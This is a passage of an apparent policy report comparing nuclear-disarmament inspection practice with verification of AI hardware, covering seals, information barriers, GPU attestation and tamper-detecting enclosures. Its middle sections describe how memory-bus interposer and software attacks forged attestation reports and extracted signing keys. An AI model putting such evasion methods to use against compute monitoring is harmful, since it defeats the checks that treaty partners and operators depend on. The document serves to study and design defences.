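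The partners' 2015 report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. It warns that inspectors who get to know a consistent, helpful host may confuse the two. In 2009 the inspectors called Torland's cooperation exemplary, and relations grew friendlier as the week went on. From 2013 the partners ran six exercises with students from countries including Egypt, Russia and the United States so that King's College London could study how inspectors gain and lose confidence.

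### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries held another exercise with the roles reversed. Britons played Torland and Norwegians played the inspectors. The exercise took place at a site belonging to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They limited the exercise to a preliminary visit to a storage building, where the inspectors wanted to try out seals on a container.

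The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) describes two frustrating days in which Torland would not release maps, allow GPS readings or explain how the container was built, so the inspectors could not tell whether a seal on its lid would cover every way in. Torland allowed four inspectors at a time into the facility for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors thought this meant 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts counted all the time in the building, including the time spent changing into protective clothing, which took up a good part of the visit.

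Torland again insisted on supplying all the equipment, so the two sides tried random selection. Torland offered a batch of seals of an agreed type, and the inspectors picked two sets. They took the first set away to cut up and analyse. The hosts carried the second set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight until Torland's staff put the seals on the container.

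The method relies on Torland not knowing in advance which seals the inspectors will take apart. If it has doctored many of them, the laboratory will probably receive a doctored one. But both sides lost sight of the second set at points between the selection and the container. Torland could have swapped the seals in the bag at one of those points, and the analysis of the first set would not have shown whether the seals on the lid were doctored. The seals therefore need their own chain of custody from selection to use, and in this case it broke over a distance of perhaps a few hundred metres.

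The inspectors finished the 2010 visit with low confidence in what they had learned. The partners concluded that inspections are more successful when the host cooperates. This is probably true, but the comparison with 2009 is weak evidence for it, because the 2010 visit was also shorter, covered less and took place in an unfamiliar building with stricter safety rules. The 2010 exercise is the better guide to inspections between rival states. The 2015 paper sensibly recommends that the parties agree on clear procedures beforehand, since the host's attitude may change after the treaty comes into force.

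### Equipment that neither side trusts

Both exercises ran into the same conflict over who supplies the detector. The hosts fear that a detector the inspectors bring into a weapons plant will also record secrets, while the inspectors fear that one supplied by the hosts will show whatever the hosts want.

According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, an acceptable device would have to be approved by both parties against an agreed specification, be unable to acquire sensitive information, and perform only the agreed tasks. Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, lists custody of the monitoring equipment in secure facilities among the key challenges, along with custody of the weapons. A detector that both sides approved is of little use months later if the host has kept it in the meantime.

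The UK and Norway put most of their technical effort into one such device, an information barrier, which takes a sensitive measurement and shows only whether the result passes an agreed test. Theirs measures the gamma rays coming through the wall of a container. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the pattern identifies the isotopes inside. The electronics compare the pattern with the agreed criterion, light a green lamp for a match or a red one for no match, and then delete the data.

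In 2009 two prototypes, one built by the UK and the other by Norway from the same design, tested for cobalt-60. The inspectors used the system four times during the exercise, and it gave the expected green light each time. By 2015 the instrument could measure plutonium and check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold, since a high ratio is typical of plutonium for weapons. In the autumn of 2012 the team tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of several hundred grams with different ratios. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the instrument against internationally recognised reference samples.

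Those were tests on known samples in a laboratory. The UK-Norway Initiative describes the instrument as a research tool and says its results are still hard to interpret for an unknown object in a working facility. A red light, for instance, could mean that the host has cheated or that the detector was badly placed, and the inspectors can't look at the data to find out which.

A yes-or-no answer protects secrets only if the parties also limit the questions. If inspectors could repeat the test with a new threshold each time, ten well-chosen thresholds would narrow the possible range of the plutonium ratio to about a thousandth of its original size. The two sides therefore have to agree on the threshold, and preferably the number of tests, before the visit. The 2010 working paper gives hosts similar advice about requests in general, because several harmless answers can together reveal something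 sensitive.

Inspectors worry that the instrument could be rigged to pass every item presented as a bomb, as a box containing only a battery and a green lamp would. They can test it on a known source and an empty container, but a host could build an instrument that gives correct readings only during tests. The partners' main safeguard is to design the instrument jointly. Experts from both countries agreed on the specification and used ordinary commercial components, which either side could buy and compare. They made the instrument modular so that inspectors could ask for a part to be swapped and take the original away to examine. After a measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

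This exception is a problem because the data processor is the part a dishonest host would most like to alter. The hosts have to keep or destroy it because its memory might hold traces of the measurement. The inspectors can still examine an identical processor from the same batch before the measurement, but they then rely again on random selection and on watching the plastic bag.

The team also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to learn which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read, but an inspector who checks that version must also trust the compiler, the program that translates it into the instructions the chip runs. Assembly code corresponds closely to those instructions, so the inspector has less to take on trust, but it is harder to read and more tedious to check.

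Other exercises have balanced the hosts' secrecy and the inspectors' confidence differently. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and the UK played two nuclear powers, "Tachonia" and "Avalonia", which negotiated over both the measuring equipment and the custody equipment (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). In a 2022 exercise at Jülich in Germany, the hosts carried out every inspection task themselves at the inspectors' request (*nudive2022 documentation*). This arrangement is the safest for the hosts' secrets, but inspectors have to judge from a distance whether the hosts have done the job properly.

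### LETTERPRESS

The United States and Sweden joined the UK and Norway in 2015 to form the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In October 2017, after two years of preparation, the four countries ran an exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons store in England. They called it the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*.

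LETTERPRESS covered more of a warhead's life than the earlier exercises. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), it included the stages between a warhead's removal from deployment and its delivery for dismantlement, and tested custody through storage and transport. It also simulated checks on warheads that the host was keeping in service, and compared them with those due for dismantling. Sandia National Laboratories' *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* (2016) surveys custody technologies that the exercise might use. According to this overview, a working group from the four countries planned the exercise around mock items that would resemble treaty items without revealing anything useful to a bomb-maker.

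Keeping some warheads in service makes the custody problem harder. In 2009 the inspectors had one bomb to follow, and any second bomb was suspicious. At a working base, similar containers come and go for legitimate reasons, so an inspector must establish which stream each one belongs to and whether the host has declared them all. The LETTERPRESS players therefore also tested ways to confirm that the host had declared everything on the site.

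The 2018 statement sets out what the partners wanted to learn, as they were still evaluating the exercise. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) later judged, in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, that the multinational inspection team had succeeded within the simulation, and that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. They were organisers assessing their own exercise, and the result is about whether four friendly governments can work together as inspectors. The partnership then set up separate programmes on verification strategies and technologies, which were to run until 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

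### From nuclear stores to AI servers

Much the same conflict over equipment would arise in a data centre. An operator would not want a foreign inspector to plug a laptop into a machine that holds model weights or customers' data, and the inspector would have little reason to trust a reading from the operator's laptop. Several of the nuclear remedies would also apply there. Inspectors could add their own random mark to seals that the operator supplies. They could choose seal readers at random and take some apart. Both sides would need enough staff for escorts and would have to agree on how to define the length of a visit.

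An information barrier is harder to adapt to AI hardware. The nearest equivalent would be a jointly designed reader that compares a server's firmware with an agreed version and shows a green or red light. But the reader has to get the firmware from the server, and an altered server might supply a clean copy while running something else. Plutonium measurements avoid this problem because the gamma rays come from the plutonium itself, and the host can't change what it emits. The firmware reader would need either a way to read the memory chip without relying on the server, or a signature from a part of the server that both sides trust.

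The larger difference between plutonium and AI hardware is what inspectors can do after continuity is lost. Plutonium-239 has the same properties in every country, and laboratories have reference samples to calibrate their detectors. If inspectors find a broken seal on a container of plutonium, they can measure how much is there and fix a new seal. It doesn't matter much where the plutonium was in the meantime, as long as it is all back. No such measurement can show that a server has no implant. After a gap, the inspecting party would have to repeat the first inspection, with the same risk of missing something, or replace the suspect parts, or stop trusting the server.

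Removing plutonium from a store makes the store lighter, so re-measurement can reveal the loss. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough to make a bomb. But copying model weights from a server leaves the originals unchanged, and they still pass every check. Re-measurement therefore doesn't help a buyer or treaty partner whose main fear is copying.

Warheads are closer to servers in this respect. A radiation reading can show that a container holds the right kind of plutonium, but cannot prove that it is the same core as before. If the chain of custody breaks, inspectors face the initialisation problem again. The first inspection is easier for servers, because no treaty forbids inspectors to open one and photograph its circuit boards, although manufacturers will guard their chip designs.

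Nuclear material can also stay untouched in a store for years, while a server needs power, cooling, repairs and updates. If a site has 10,000 servers and opens each one once a year on average, staff have to replace and record about 27 seals a day. An electronic seal paired with a camera would suit servers better than a wire and capsule. If the seal's log shows that a lid was open from 2:14 to 2:31 a.m., a reviewer has 17 minutes of footage to watch. The footage may show a technician replacing a network card, but it won't show whether the new card is sound.

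The number of seals is also daunting. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. Checking one seal on each server twice a year would take 25,000 checks a year, about as many as the IAEA makes worldwide. The IAEA had 858 safeguards staff in 2022 and a budget of about €178 million, including voluntary contributions. Seal checks in one building would cost far less, because the IAEA's budget also pays for travel, measurements and analysis. Sealing a locked cage of servers instead of every lid would still make sense, provided technicians visit the cage rarely enough for somebody to watch them each time.

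Nuclear practice works best for accelerators that are switched off. Crates of H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse need no cooling or updates and have no network connection. Inspectors could seal the crates and put a camera on the door. If the seals and the camera both failed, inspectors could open the crates and check the identity of every chip. That would restore the count, as a new measurement does for plutonium, but would not show whether somebody had altered a chip in the meantime.

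## GPU attestation and the 2025 attacks on it

An inspector who opened the crates in Hong Kong could install each H200 in a server and identify it by attestation instead of by its label. But anyone relying on the signed reply must also trust the processor that works beside the GPU, and in 2025 researchers forged that processor's signature with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### How a GPU proves what it is

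Nvidia's data-centre GPUs attest as part of confidential computing, a mode meant to keep a customer's data secret even from the company that runs the server. The GPU relies on the server's main processor, which runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from everything else on the server. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

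Nvidia has published few details of how its part works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from open-source drivers, patents and experiments on a Hopper-generation H100. It goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the GPU. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
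2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It also measures the firmware, which means calculating a short code that would come out differently if the firmware had changed.
3. The GPU combines its secret with some of these measurements to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. A checking program in the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU to Nvidia. It asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
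5. The program sends a new random number, which rules out a recorded reply, and the GPU returns a signed report containing 64 measurement records.
6. The program downloads Nvidia's reference values, the measurements that genuine firmware should produce, and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

The checking program uses its own copy of Nvidia's top certificate, because altered software on the server could supply a false one.

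Nvidia's current Blackwell GPUs follow the same pattern. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a remote customer checking signed reports from both an Intel processor and the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. The processor's report shows that the program checking the GPU is genuine and runs in a protected environment. If someone can forge that report, a malicious program could be passing on the GPU's report.

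### What a signature can replace

The inspector in Hungary could record the certificate of every GPU in the server before closing the lid. A colleague in Türkiye could then switch the server on and ask each GPU for a signed report. The signature would act as a serial number that nobody can move to another machine, and a GPU with altered firmware should give measurements that don't match the expected values.

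The attestation report covers only the GPU and its firmware. It doesn't show where the GPU is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, or who has had the server since the inspection.

The attestation report also leaves out most of the circuitry around the GPU. In a server with eight Nvidia B300 Blackwell GPUs, switches carry data between them. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can verify the processor and the GPUs and see whether the switches are healthy, but cannot yet get signed evidence of the software that manages the switches or of how they route data. An implant on the motherboard or a network card could also leave every GPU measurement unchanged.

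A flaw that was there at manufacture would also pass attestation. The reference values come from Nvidia, so a match shows only that the GPU runs firmware Nvidia approved, and that firmware could contain a back door. Outsiders can't easily rule one out because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million locations in an H100's control registers from the untrusted side of the server. With confidential computing on, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. No public document explains what those locations are for, and the team asked Nvidia to explain them. They may well be harmless management settings.

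### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Confidential computing encrypts the server's main memory, so someone who taps the connection between the processor and the memory should see only scrambled data. In all three 2025 attacks, researchers put a small circuit board, called an interposer, on that connection. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

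The table summarises the results. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | Physical access | Consequence for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Under $1,000 | To the server's memory, for under 45 minutes | The team extracted a signing key and forged reports |
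| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | The team got into protected memory, which can expose SGX signing keys |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Under $1,000 | To the server's memory, for about 15 minutes | The team forged Intel reports and passed Nvidia's GPU attestation without protection |

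The WireTap team said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that its extracted keys would let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this technology. A news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives a time of only three minutes for TEE.fail and adds that the attacker must also control the operating system, which a dishonest host already does.

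TEE.fail matters most for AI servers because it worked on current processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report extracting keys from machines that Intel's system rated fully trusted and up to date. They built the equipment from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier study had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

The researchers did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, because they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. The processor's report should have exposed this, but they could forge that report. They then ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation.

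This is reassuring for an exporter who only wants to know whether a particular GPU still exists and works, because the signature did come from a real GPU. It is much worse for a company that has sent model weights to a foreign data centre. The company could receive two valid-looking reports and release the decryption key, giving the weights to a machine that the host can read.

### Why Intel and AMD are not issuing a patch

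Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to stop the first two attacks, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not assign them a CVE (a public vulnerability identifier). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out mitigations, on the grounds that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

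Schneier objects to leaving physical access out of scope. The vendors disclosed this limit, but his objection is strong because cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from themselves, and they own the buildings where the servers are kept. Nvidia's assumptions also differ from those of the processor makers. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia allows for an attacker who can reach the server and its memory, and excludes only sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip's package. But its GPUs depend on processors whose makers don't promise protection against that attacker.

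A software update could not fix the weakness. The processors affected in 2025 always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, and an attacker can learn from the repetition. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so servers already in data centres will keep the weakness until somebody replaces their processors.

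Intel did suggest one partial defence, an optional integrity mode on its newer server processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

### Newer attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) disclosed an interposer with $159 worth of parts, not counting labour or development. An attacker who controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install it, and the rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel TDX, the team made a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation as trusted, even with the stronger integrity mode on. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models.

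DDRop's interposer is small enough to leave in place, and it runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop paper lists tampering during transit, dishonest data-centre staff and government orders among the ways an attacker could plant an interposer.

Other attacks need no physical access. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD's recent EPYC server processors, and it worked every time. AMD issued firmware updates (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). Another software attack on the same part of AMD's design, *Mior* (2026), also produced valid reports for a machine that should have failed attestation.

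An update can stop further attacks of this kind, but it can't undo the theft of a secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. An attacker who did this before the server's owner installed the fix could still sign attestation reports for that server, even though it would look fully updated.

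### One gap in the custody record

Suppose the Hungarian server's processor has the weakness that TEE.fail exploited, and the server spends a night in a warehouse near Sofia with nobody recorded as responsible for it. Somebody opens it, extracts the processor's signing key, removes their equipment and closes the lid. The server arrives in Türkiye with nothing inside it changed. Three years later the inspecting party receives a report with a valid signature, which could have come from the server or from anybody with a copy of the key.

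After that one night, every signature from the processor is in doubt, however careful the host has been since. Reports that the inspecting party received and checked before then are still good, because each contains a random number sent on the day of the report. Re-inspection in Türkiye might not help, because copying a key leaves no evidence. KU Leuven likewise warned that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

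Attestation therefore still needs seals and custody records. If a competent person has checked that a good seal on the lid is intact, the missing hours in Sofia matter much less. If the seal is missing, the inspecting party should assume that the key has been copied, even if the server passes every electronic check.

The risk to a shipment depends on what it contains and on whether an attacker has the time and power to run it. A crate of loose GPUs has no processor key to steal. The researchers attacked running servers whose software they controlled, so a night in a warehouse with a power supply is more dangerous than a ten-minute stop at a petrol station. Planting a device takes only minutes, but an inspector could find it later.

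One remedy is to change the processor's identity after delivery. The Ritual engineer explains that a factory reset of Intel's system gives the processor a new platform identifier, so reports forged under the old one no longer match current records. An inspector in Türkiye could check the memory slots for planted devices, reset the processor and record the new identifier. She would then have to refuse anything signed under the old identifier. This remedy doesn't work for Nvidia's key, which is permanent.

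A reset helps a buyer who distrusts the courier, because the buyer guards the server from then on. A treaty partner who distrusts the host needs an enclosure that erases the keys when somebody opens it, or a guard whom the host does not control, because the host could otherwise extract the new key a week after the reset.

### Lists of parts from the factory

GPU attestation doesn't cover most of a server's parts, and some manufacturers address this by signing a list of the server's parts at the factory. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has defined a format for this list, called a platform certificate, and Dell offers its own version, Secured Component Verification. The list identifies parts such as the processor, memory modules, drives and network cards. On delivery, the buyer runs a program that reads the identifiers of the parts in the server and compares them with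 the list.

If somebody in the Sofia warehouse replaced a network card with an ordinary one of the same model, the buyer would see a different serial number. But most parts report a serial number without signing it, so a careful attacker could make a false card report the right one. An interposer may not appear in the list of parts, because the memory module behind it still responds normally. The list catches careless substitutions and honest mistakes well, but a buyer worried about a state attacker would still need to open the machine and inspect it.

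The list also goes out of date the first time a repair replaces a part. Somebody has to sign a new entry for each replacement, and if only the host's technicians sign, a treaty partner is relying on the host's word. The manufacturer or the inspecting party could sign instead, but repairs would be slower.

### Tying a chip to a known building

Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, said of the user's position, "We don't know where the hardware is" (interview reproduced in Wombatech, 2025). The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so the engineer could run it in a basement and produce a report just like one from a Google data centre. Unlike Microsoft's Azure, Google adds no signature of its own to show that the processor is in its building.

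*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that the owner of the data centre vouch for the machine, for instance through a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, while the processor maker still vouches for the processor. The design assumes that the owner would not tamper with servers because discovery would ruin its reputation. That assumption is plausible for a large cloud company with thousands of customers, but much less so for a firm like Company-1 in the Supermicro case, whose main business was allegedly deceiving its supplier.

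An alliance of companies has built a different version around a public registry of machines. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that several members check and sign every entry, using audits and site visits, and that no group can change the registry alone. Two rival governments could adapt this rule by having an inspector from each side sign every entry. Someone would have to repeat the visits or arrange for the host to report every machine that leaves.

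Intel has published a standard way for owners to sign such statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let a small hosting company vouch for its processors on the same terms as Google. The standard is optional, and the tools for it had not shipped when the Ritual engineer wrote. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter approach, in which users accept only a list of individual processors that they know to be in secure places. This could be easier under a treaty than in an open network, because a treaty would start with a declared list of servers.

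All of these schemes depend on the site's physical security. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, which would make it hard for an outsider to fit an interposer but would not stop a government that can order the operator to cooperate. The Ritual engineer points out that American authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. Their number is little evidence of how often a government would order an attack on hardware, but their secrecy suggests that a cloud company might be unable to tell a foreign customer what it had been made to do.

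### Revocation and reliance on the maker

When Nvidia learns that somebody has compromised a GPU's key, it can revoke the certificate, and checking programs will then reject the chip. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes the company's online service, which gives the current status of each certificate. But a manufacturer may not find out that a key has been compromised. In the TEE.fail tests, the processors still had Intel's best rating after the team had taken their keys, because Intel had no way to notice.

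Revoking every processor with a known weakness would be safer but drastic. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server technology of this kind on the market, so revocation would lock honest operators out of their own systems while they waited for new hardware. As a middle course, an inspecting party could keep its own list and distrust any processor with a gap in its custody record, regardless of Intel's rating.

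Using another company's checking service doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on Nvidia. Intel runs a service that can check a processor and an Nvidia GPU together, but it sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service to be checked. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's service issues no result. If a treaty treated every missing result as a violation, a computer failure in another country would put honest hosts in violation.

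Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, which is convenient for the US Commerce Department but a concern for a Chinese operator. During a dispute, Washington could order Nvidia to revoke certificates, which would make sound servers fail their checks. The operator may also wonder whether the makers could sign attestations for a machine that doesn't exist. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the processors they sell, but labels this as speculation. Outsiders can't find out by examining a chip, because any copy of its secrets would be kept elsewhere.

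Two governments could rely less on Nvidia if both governments' inspectors recorded every GPU's certificate before shipment and saved the reference values for its firmware. They could then check a GPU's signature years later without contacting Nvidia. However, they would miss any later revocations and would need new reference values from Nvidia for the next firmware update. They would also still have to trust that Nvidia had put each GPU's key in only one chip.

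## Enclosures that detect intrusion, from security modules to AI servers

The TEE.fail processors did not react when the researchers took their keys, whereas banks have long used hardware security modules, which erase their keys when somebody breaks in. Each module is a small computer that stores secret keys and uses them on request without releasing them, for example to check the PIN a customer types into a cash machine. Several groups want to give AI accelerators similar protection, but accelerators give off far more heat than a security module and need much faster connections to neighbouring hardware.

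### The IBM 4758 and its successors

The IBM 4758, released in the late 1990s, is a card that plugs into a server. A wrapping around its circuits contains a mesh of thin conducting lines, and a sensor inside checks the mesh continuously. If a drill or blade breaks a line, the card erases its cryptographic keys. The keys are stored in memory that needs constant power, so erasing them takes a fraction of a second. A battery keeps the memory and the sensor running when the server is off.

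Other sensors guard against attacks that leave the mesh intact. Extreme cold, for instance, can preserve memory contents after the power goes off, so the module erases its keys if the temperature falls too far.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) describes the mesh of a later module, the IBM 4765. The mesh's lines wind back and forth over four layers, and on the most sensitive layer they are at most 0.3 mm apart. The pattern varies between modules, so an attacker who takes one apart doesn't learn the exact layout of the next. An opaque resin that is hard to dissolve covers the mesh.

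HP's Atalla module was much simpler, with two covers clamped together, lines a millimetre wide and ten batteries. Even so, one version earned level 4, the top rating under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. So a buyer can't assume that two modules with the same rating are equally hard to open.

These modules have a good record, as far as anyone outside the industry can tell. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices on sale with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They were unsure how well the devices would resist attack by a state, and a state that had found a way in would probably keep it secret.

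In the best-known attack on the 4758, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge University extracted keys in 2001 by exploiting flaws in the commands that the module's banking software accepted. The attack did not touch the mesh, and it shows that an enclosure protects against people who open it but not against mistakes in the software inside.

### Why a missing key is better evidence than a torn sticker

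Suppose the inspector in Hungary puts a module like this in the server and records the public half of a key the module generated. A year later, she sends the module a new random number from her office. If the module returns a valid signature, the key still exists, so the module has not detected a break-in.

An intruder may be able to repair or replace a torn sticker, but nobody can restore a key when no copy exists. The anti-evidence seals from Los Alamos used the same principle. A networked module is more convenient because the inspector can query it every day from another country without sending anyone to look at it.

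This works only if the key has never been outside the module, the sensors detect the intrusion, and the module erases the key before anyone can read it. The server processors in the TEE.fail tests had no mesh around their memory connections, so the researchers could attach their equipment without triggering a tamper response.

A missing answer is much harder to interpret than a correct one. The module may have erased its key because somebody drilled into it, but the battery may also have died, or a technician may have unplugged the network cable. The inspector should stop relying on the server until somebody has visited it, but she has no grounds yet to accuse the host.

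### The key at the top of the internet's address system

The internet's domain name system turns names into numerical addresses. Since 2010, one key has been at the top of a chain of signatures that lets computers detect forged answers. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key in security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California. For more than a decade, ICANN used modules made by AEP. Immler and colleagues list AEP's design among those with battery-powered monitoring.

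Between uses, each module stays in a safe, inside a numbered tamper-evident bag. ICANN normally holds a ceremony four times a year to use the key. An administrator takes out the module and reads aloud the number on the bag and the serial number on the module, and the people present check both against the record of the previous ceremony. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site must provide access to their smart cards before the module will work. The volunteers come from several countries and do not work for ICANN. At the end, the module goes into a new bag, and a witness records the bag's number for the next ceremony. ICANN publishes the scripts and the video.

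Anyone at a root-key ceremony can look up the bag's number from the previous ceremony, whereas New Jersey's poll workers had no list of correct seal numbers. The bag is ordinary, and the Los Alamos results suggest that a practised attacker could defeat it, but the attacker would also have to get into the safe and then past the module's own sensors. The bag is useful mainly because it can show that somebody has handled the module, even if they failed to open it.

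These ceremonies take a roomful of people to check a handful of modules. They can also be delayed by simple faults. In February 2020, the lock on a safe in California failed, and ICANN had to postpone the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled it open. Nobody could hold a ceremony for each of 10,000 servers. Ceremonies could more realistically protect the few keys that sign the firmware or the inspection records for all of them, with volunteers from each country that relies on the records taking part.

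### Covers that supply their own key

The battery causes problems, especially during shipping. The manufacturer has to switch on the sensors at the factory, and heat or rough handling in transit can set them off. According to Immler and colleagues, companies therefore usually send such modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. Even in service, the IBM 4765 is rated only for 10 to 35°C.

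Their alternative is a cover that works as a physical unclonable function. They make it from ordinary flexible circuit board, with a fine mesh of electrodes, and it works like this:

1. At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitance between the electrodes, meaning how much electric charge they hold at a given voltage. Small manufacturing differences make the values different for every cover.
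2. The circuit derives a key from these values and encrypts the device's secrets with it. It then discards the key and keeps only some correction data, which help it get the same key from slightly different measurements later.
3. While the power is off, the key does not exist anywhere, so there is nothing for a battery to protect.
4. When the power returns, the circuit looks for breaks and short circuits in the mesh, measures the capacitances again and rebuilds the key.
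5. If somebody has damaged the cover, the circuit can't rebuild the key and the secrets stay unreadable. If the cover is intact, the circuit keeps monitoring it while the device runs.

The team made 115 covers to study how much they varied, attacked some, and tested them under different environmental conditions. They designed the cover to detect holes at least 0.3 mm across and aimed for security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below the top. They did not claim the cover would stop every attack. That sample is large enough to compare covers, but too small to establish the failure rate that a large operator would care about.

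Petrie and Aarne write that rebuilding a key from such a cover may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device. They would pair the cover with sensors that react within milliseconds. The cover also protects only secrets that are unique to the device. If an operator encrypts the accelerator's firmware to make a damaged device useless, one leaked copy could unlock all the other devices.

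### Monitoring a whole server by radio

Wrapping a large server in a mesh is difficult, and the mesh can't be closed again after someone opens it for a repair. *Anti-Tamper Radio* describes a method that needs only a metal case and a few antennas. One antenna sends radio waves, and another receives them after they bounce off surfaces inside the case. Opening the lid or inserting a metal object changes the pattern of the received waves, and the monitoring system raises an alarm.

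In an empty metal box, the researchers could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. They then tested a working Dell server with fans and cables. For ten days, a robot lowered a needle 1 mm thick through holes in the lid to a depth of 40 mm, while the server switched between idling and full load about every three hours. The processor's temperature swung by more than 20°C.

Normal operation also changes the radio pattern, so the researchers first took 300 measurements without the needle. They ignored the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most, then set the alarm threshold so that no normal measurement during the test would trigger it. At that threshold, a laboratory analyser detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the time. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

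The result is impressive for the part of the server the antennas covered. But the needle could reach the inside through 170 holes, and the researchers left out 53, most of them in a region where the antennas were not sensitive enough. The antennas would probably also cover the underside of the circuit board poorly. The researchers did not try plastic probes with tiny metal tips, which would disturb the radio waves less than the needle.

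The absence of false alarms is less impressive, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce it. A ten-day test of one server is also little evidence about a fleet. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent a month, a tester would need about 3,000 server-months without a false alarm, for example 250 servers running for a year.

### The flexHEG proposal

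An enclosure can keep intruders out of an accelerator, but it doesn't show how the owner uses the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG that would do both. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work.

The first component is the "guarantee processor", a small computer beside the accelerator that checks how the accelerator is used. For example, it might count the operations in a training run and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the model or the exact total. The second component is a secure enclosure around both chips, which keeps the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor or feeding it false data.

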